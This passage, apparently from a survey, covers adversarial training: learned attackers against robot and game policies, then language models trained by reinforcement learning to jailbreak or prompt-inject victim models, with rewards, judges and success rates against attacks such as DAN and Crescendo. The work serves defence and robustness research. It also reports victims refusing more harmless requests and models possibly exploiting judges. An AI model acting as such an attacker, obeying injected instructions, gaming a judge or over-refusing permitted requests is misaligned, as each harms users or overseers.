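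Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents a victim needs depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many states it has. This would explain why two opponents were enough in Simple Push and 80 were not in Laser Tag, but two games are too few to establish it. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that on a limited budget, the program has to stop each opponent's training early, which fills the population with weak opponents.

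### Attackers that stop improving

In their study of humanoid robots, Zhang and colleagues (2025) decided against a zero-sum attacker because the attacker may stop improving and leave the victim overfitted to it. They attribute this point to earlier analyses but don't name any.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) contains a matching analysis for image classifiers. An attacker wants the classifier to make errors, but an image is either misclassified or not, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Attackers therefore maximize a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

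Suppose one change to an image gives the correct label a probability of 36% and two wrong labels 32% each. Another change gives the correct label 38% and the wrong ones 41% and 21%. The attacker picks the first change because its cross-entropy is higher (1.02 against 0.97), but only the second causes an error, since it makes a wrong label the most likely. Robey and colleagues proved that the two players must have different objectives for the guarantees about classification error to hold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the resulting algorithm avoids the overfitting and is competitive on a standard set of small images.

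The argument applies only partly to robots. A policy gradient needs only the return, so an attacker can train directly on falls, even though falling is a binary outcome. But the victim's training reward is a proxy for staying upright, because it also includes terms for matching a commanded speed and moving smoothly. An attacker trained on the negative of that reward might learn to make the robot walk at the wrong speed instead of making it fall.

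Zhang and colleagues instead trained their attacker to maximize its own return, which it earns when the robot falls or becomes unstable, minus the robot's return. The attacker has no body and acts by disturbing the robot's sensor readings, joint commands and motor strength. At each step it also chooses whether to attack, and it incurs a penalty λ if it does. With λ = 0.1, an attack is worthwhile only if it raises the attacker's expected return by more than 0.1.

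They added the penalty because constant attacks made the robot overcautious. With it, the attacker learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and attack when it was about to climb stairs. The robot learned best with λ at about 0.1. Much lower values led to many pointless attacks, and much higher values led to too few useful attacks.

Training alternates as in ATLA, but starts from a robot that can already walk. In simulation, robots that had trained with random disturbances completed 94% of runs under random disturbances and none under the learned attack. Robots that had trained against the attacker completed 97% of runs under random disturbances and 96% under the learned attack. Zhang and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished robots, so the 96% may overstate their robustness.

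The tests on a real robot, the Unitree G1, avoid this problem because the terrain was not the attacker's work. The robot crossed each type of terrain 20 times with each policy:

| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Successes rose from 64 to 90 out of 100, far more than chance would explain, although the difference on gravel alone (14 versus 18 out of 20) could be luck. In a 48-second dance, the robot trained with random disturbances lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the one trained against the attacker finished.

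These results are good evidence for training against a learned attacker, but they don't test the argument about zero-sum games. Zhang and colleagues compared their attacker with random disturbances and with an attacker that never pauses, not with one trained on the plain reversed reward.

### Attackers that ruin the game

The self-sabotage that Lauffer and colleagues describe also leaves a learning victim with nothing to learn. In their example, two partners always receive the same reward. The victim chooses A or B, and the attacker chooses C, D or E. These payoffs fit their description:

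| | Attacker plays C | Attacker plays D | Attacker plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Victim plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the victim plays A with probability p, it expects p points against C, 1 − p against D and −1 against E. An attacker trained on the victim's reversed reward always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so both its actions have an advantage of zero. Its policy gradient is therefore also zero, and training against this attacker doesn't improve it.

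Lauffer and colleagues require the attacker to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner might follow. C is the best response to A, and D is the best response to B. E is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. Against a victim that always plays A, the most harmful rational choice is D, which gives the victim 0. This time the victim can learn, because playing B more often would raise its reward. Its worst-case expected reward is now the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is highest when p is one half, which gives the victim an expected 0.5 points against any rational partner.

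In a zero-sum game, the rule has no effect, because the attack that lowers the victim's reward most also raises the attacker's reward most. That attack is therefore already a best response to the victim.

The rule also has a drawback. In another of their examples, both partners get 1 whenever the attacker plays E, and 0.9 or 0 otherwise. A rational attacker always plays E, so the victim never practises with a partner that mistakenly plays C or D. This kind of training prepares a victim for rational partners with unfamiliar habits, but not for partners who make mistakes or for a traitor who wants the team to fail.

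### How rational policy gradient enforces the rule

A program can't check every policy a partner might follow, so rational policy gradient, the algorithm Lauffer and colleagues developed, gives the attacker a training partner called a manipulator. The attacker learns to earn as much as it can with the manipulator, which keeps it rational. The manipulator is trained to make the attacker learn habits that hurt the victim. In the matrix game, the manipulator plays B, the attacker learns to answer with D, and a victim that plays A gets nothing.

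Each update works as follows:

1. The program copies the attacker and lets the copy take one or more learning steps with the manipulator.
2. The updated copy plays with the victim, and the program records the victim's reward.
3. The program differentiates through the copy's learning steps to find how a change in the manipulator would have changed that reward. It then adjusts the manipulator to lower it.
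4. The real attacker takes one ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

If the aim is to make the victim more robust, the victim also trains against the attacker to raise its own reward. The attacker is discarded after training.

The manipulator could cheat by keeping the attacker's training so unusual that the attacker is merely confused when it plays the victim. To prevent this, the attacker is trained to do well in games with the victim for a small part of its training. If this part is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

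Lauffer and colleagues tested the attack in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. A self-play victim earned 240 points with its usual partner and 4.6 with the rational attacker. The victim had learned to expect the cooks to circle each other clockwise, but the attacker moved counterclockwise, so they blocked each other. This is a real flaw, since a reasonable partner might well move counterclockwise too.

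In a second game, two agents collect red or green coins without seeing each other, and they score if they then meet with the same colour. The table gives the average reward of victims trained in four ways. The regret attack is a rational attack in which the attacker is rewarded for how much more another trained partner earns with it than the victim does.

| Victim's training | Reward at end of training | Plain reversed reward | Rational attack | Regret attack |
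|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a plain attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational attacker | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational regret attacker | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Every victim scores zero against the plain attacker because that attacker collects no coins, so these scores can't be used to tell a robust victim from a fragile one. A victim that trained against the plain attacker learned nothing. Victims from both kinds of rational training scored at least 0.72 under either rational attack, while the self-play victim fell to 0.16 under the regret attack. The basic rational attack exposed almost none of that weakness, so a good score against the basic attack is weak evidence of robustness.

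Sabotage also affects attempts to build a varied population of partners. One method rewards agents for doing well with their own partner and badly with everyone else's. In Overcooked, its agents earned 240 points with their own partners and about 1 with others. They stood in front of the plates to stop the other partners from finishing dishes. With manipulators, the agents earned 240 in both cases, which suggests that this kitchen allows few different strategies.

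The manipulators made this population method about three times slower. The manipulator also has a harder credit assignment problem than an ordinary attacker, because it affects the victim only through what the attacker learns from it. Its gradient estimates are noisy, so it needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler algorithm than PPO because PPO's limit on each update might interfere with differentiating through the learning steps. They have no proof that the attacker ends up rational. In the matrix game, training settled on the even mixture of A and B only when the manipulator looked enough learning steps ahead.

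## Language models trained to attack language models

A language model can also be the attacker, writing messages meant to make another model, the victim, do something its developer has forbidden, such as giving harmful information. A judge, usually a third model, scores the victim's reply for harm. Developers train the victim to keep this score low and the attacker to raise it, so the attacker's reward is again roughly the reverse of the victim's. Most of the recent studies train both models, so the victim here keeps learning unless described as frozen.

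### The judge's score as a reward

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of this reward. A judge scores how far each of the victim's replies fulfils a harmful request, giving a number h between 0 and 1. The attacker receives h and the victim receives 1 − h. The two rewards always sum to 1, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the contest is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

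A victim could win this game by refusing every request. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reflections and Fragments* that such a victim is at an equilibrium if refusals never cause harm. No attacker can beat it, and no other policy scores higher. Developers therefore mix in harmless requests and reward the victim for answering them helpfully. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, also reward the attacker when the victim refuses a harmless request.

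Liu and colleagues proved that at an equilibrium of their basic zero-sum game, the judge would rate the victim's reply to every possible prompt as safe. They assume a plain refusal scores 0 and harmful replies score below 0. The victim can always score 0 by refusing, so at an equilibrium it must score at least 0 even on the worst prompt the attacker could find. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safe" here means only that the judge approves.

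Other researchers dropped the zero-sum reward. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the two models' goals are different but not perfectly opposed. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an OpenAI attacker that earns a reward for causing a valid failure and nothing for an attack that breaks the rules of the scenario. Its victims earn theirs for resisting the attack and completing their original task. If a victim ignores the attack but fails at the task, neither side achieves its goal.

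The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, but a judge can make mistakes, and either model may learn to exploit them. Liu and colleagues tested their victims with judges that were not used in training, and the victims still improved, so the victims probably had not just learned to exploit one judge's mistakes.

### Sixteen attempts at one task

Several of these attackers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The attacker makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the program compares their rewards:

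advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has 16 attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If only one attempt succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The success gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. Every token (piece of text) in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't distinguish the words that mattered from the rest.

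In the robot games, this comparison requires saving and restoring a simulator's state. It is easier with language models because the starting state is only a piece of text. In the experiment in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the victim also answered without random sampling, which removed another source of noise.

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average. No attempt has an advantage, and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all 16 succeed. With a success rate of p, the chance that a group contains no success is (1 − p)¹⁶:

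| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.002% |

At a 1% success rate, the attacker needs about 108 attempts on average to produce one group with a success. Most early attempts against a strong victim are therefore wasted, because the reward is nearly constant.

Bullwinkel and colleagues reduced this waste in two ways. Their judge gives graded scores, so failed attempts can still receive different rewards. They also scored the attacker's own message separately for coherence and staying on task, because h depends only on the victim's reply. They standardized each score within the group before adding them. Otherwise, a score that varies by 0.3 would overwhelm one that varies by 0.03.

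They also trained the attacker alone before the victim began to learn. When both started untrained, the victim dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Without the attacker's head start, a standard set of harmful prompts succeeded against the finished victim 32% of the time, compared with 22% for the full method. The three runs without the head start varied widely, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

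### How Tava's attackers lost variety

Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, against a smaller victim, Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker made 16 attempts at each of 96 harmful requests, or 1,536 in total, and received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After two updates, the victim was trained on up to 64 of the successful attacks to prefer a refusal to its harmful answer. It was also trained to answer harmless requests. Tava ran this experiment three times, for 12 rounds each.

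Between the first three updates and the last three, the median success rate in training rose from about 4% to 40%, and the share of groups with a learning signal rose from 39% to 89%. If all requests had been equally difficult, about 50% of groups would have had a signal at the start and nearly all at the end. The actual shares were lower, probably because some requests remained much harder than others.

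When few groups carry a signal, an update may depend on a handful of attempts. Tava used four safeguards to stabilize training:

- The program skips an update if fewer than 64 attempts have a nonzero advantage, and uses at most 512.
- The learning rate rises gradually over the first four steps of each update.
- A limit like PPO's removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% in one update.
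- The program divides each attempt's loss by a constant instead of by the attempt's length.

The last safeguard corrects a bias towards long text. Under the usual averaging, each token in a failed 300-token attempt receives only a third of the penalty it would receive in a failed 100-token attempt. No update had to be skipped, and the attackers kept improving. Despite the correction, their attacks became 1.2 to 2.1 times as long.

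To measure variety, Tava had each attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests that the attacker hadn't trained on. A separate network turned each attack into a list of numbers, and Tava calculated the average distance between attacks for the same request. By the end of the three runs, this distance had fallen by 37–39%. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original, frozen victim rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

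In two runs, variety rose by 41% and 66% before it declined. The measuring network also tends to give longer attacks higher similarity scores, and comparing attacks of similar length reduces the final loss of variety to 28–32%. But the mix of successful attacks also changed. An automated classifier sorted them into seven types, and one type's share rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

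A reward for success alone gives the attacker no reason to keep a method that works 30% of the time if another works 40% of the time. A victim that quickly learned to resist the favourite method would force the attacker to change, but Tava's attackers became more successful even against the updated victim, so they had little pressure to look for something new. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because it had no comparison with a frozen victim or a different reward. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing variety fall below the chosen threshold in all three runs, which makes the result look somewhat firmer than it is.

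### Keeping the attacks varied

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker settle on a few methods. They tried a bonus for randomness in the choice of tokens, which helped slightly but was difficult to tune. Another technique kept the token choices random but left the dominant method in place. An attacker can word the same idea in many ways, so random token choices don't necessarily produce new methods. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, which would resemble the novelty bonuses in the robot games.

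Liu and colleagues found that an attacker's attacks are more varied when the victim also learns. When their attacker trained against a frozen victim, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic. When both learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This is consistent with Tava's result, because an attacker can lose variety against a learning victim and still lose more against a frozen one. The methods also differ. For example, Liu and colleagues' attacker had to rewrite harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

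Another option is to train the attacker against several victims, which makes it more versatile. In early tests with one victim, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained it against many victims with different strengths, so that it had to find the weaknesses of each. In a test with nine frozen victims, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others. Czempin and Gleave had earlier done the reverse, using a population of attackers to make a victim more robust.

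### A score at every turn of a conversation

In a conversation, a single verdict at the end leaves the attacker to work out which of its messages mattered. La Malfa and colleagues studied conversations that can be harmful as a whole even if no single reply is. After each reply, their judge estimates how far the conversation has progressed towards harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker receives

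1.5 × (progress now − progress before)

and the victim receives the negative. If progress goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the attacker earns 0.3, 0.15 and 0.75. These rewards resemble potential-based shaping, but the final progress score isn't reset to zero. They add up to 1.2 instead of cancelling, so they can change which policy is best.

The final verdict adds another reward for each player, and these two rewards do not always cancel:

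| Verdict | Sum of the two verdict rewards | Shared part for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 0 | 0 |
| Partial success | +0.2 | +0.10 |
| Victim refused | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| Attacker posed no real threat | −1.0 | −0.50 |

The last verdict distinguishes a bad attack from a good defence, so that the victim doesn't get full credit when the attacker doesn't try.

La Malfa and colleagues split each player's total reward into a zero-sum part and the shared part in the table. If training reached an equilibrium and the shared part were then removed, a player might gain by changing its policy, but by no more than the difference between the shared part's highest and lowest values. The paper gives this limit as 0.50, but the listed values run from −0.50 to +0.10, a difference of 0.60.

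For example, an attacker might receive the same total reward for a partial success and an empty threat. If the shared part of the reward adds 0.10 to the partial success and subtracts 0.50 from the empty threat, then without it the empty threat would earn the attacker 0.60 more.

A possible gain of 0.60 is fairly large when the progress rewards total at most 1.5. The bound also limits only a player's possible gain, not how much its behaviour would change. Two equilibria with similar rewards could involve quite different attacks.

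### Attacks the victim had not trained against

The victims generally improved against unfamiliar attacks, but by very different amounts. The table gives attack success rates before and after training. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues, the fourth from Bullwinkel and colleagues, and the rest from La Malfa and colleagues. All the attacks are existing methods or prompt collections.

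| Victim | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | PAIR | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AutoDAN | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | X-Teaming | 76% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Crescendo | 73% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6 | Crescendo | 28% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Crescendo | 6.5% | 5.8% |

The first three attacks adapt to the victim, so they are a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. Crescendo also unfolds over several messages, but it works differently from the attacks La Malfa and colleagues used in training. Only Gemma's improvement against Crescendo was statistically significant. For attacks of the kind used in training, but with harmful goals from a different collection, the success rate fell from 15% to 7% against Qwen3.6 and from 42% to 36% against Gemma.

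Some of this protection came from refusing more often. On harmless requests from the same collection, Qwen3.6's refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 6.7% and Gemma's from 0.1% to 10.6%. The victim models in Liu and colleagues' work lost less of their compliance with harmless requests. The 14-billion-parameter model's compliance fell from 99.2% to 96.9% on one test and rose slightly on another.

In the largest test, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page, to train GPT-5.6. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of these attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out several datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the held-out attacks, depending on the test. It also resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote for a 2025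 competition.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections and that its normal capabilities were unaffected. That figure is weaker evidence of general robustness, because GPT-Red also supplied the attacks used in training. The human-written attacks are more independent, but they were a fixed set aimed at older models. Training a new attacker against the finished victim would be a harder test, and researchers found further weaknesses in the robots and Go programs this way.

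### What counts as a sample

Researchers measure training in the robot games in simulator steps. Gleave and colleagues' attackers each trained for 20 million steps, or about 40,000 games. Tava's attackers each made a similar number of attempts, 36,864. Each attempt had at most 300 tokens and each reply at most 600, so a run generated up to 33 million tokens. A token is comparable to a robot's action because choosing either one takes one pass through the policy network.

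Each decision takes far more computation, however. Tava's attacker has about 200,000 times as many parameters as the robot runner's 67,000-weight network, and a judge has to read every reply. Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker in about eight hours on four processor cores, while Tava needed a data-centre graphics chip with 80 GB of memory. Conversations take even more computation. In La Malfa and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wrote about 200 tokens in a typical three-turn conversation, and the victim wrote 1,000 to 3,200.

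Counting only scored attempts can also leave out much of the computation. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the victim before it submits a final attack, and only the final attack earns a reward. One sample can therefore include many of the victim's replies. Wallace and colleagues put the total computation at roughly the amount used for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

Language-model attackers have a head start over the robot attackers, which started from random networks. They can already write and reason, but that general ability is not enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-14B model whose safety training had been undone, and it succeeded on 55% of a standard set of harmful requests. A Qwen2.5-14B model that started with its safety training intact succeeded on 91% after being trained as an attacker.

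A single model can play both attacker and victim, which saves memory. Liu and colleagues trained a model this way, and it took 44–48% longer than training the victim alone on fixed attacks, mostly because the model had to write new attacks during training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* warns that sharing one network can entangle the two goals. La Malfa and colleagues measured a small conflict between the goals in a shared network, which cancelled about 0.9% of the combined update's squared size. They avoided it by giving each role its own small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen model.
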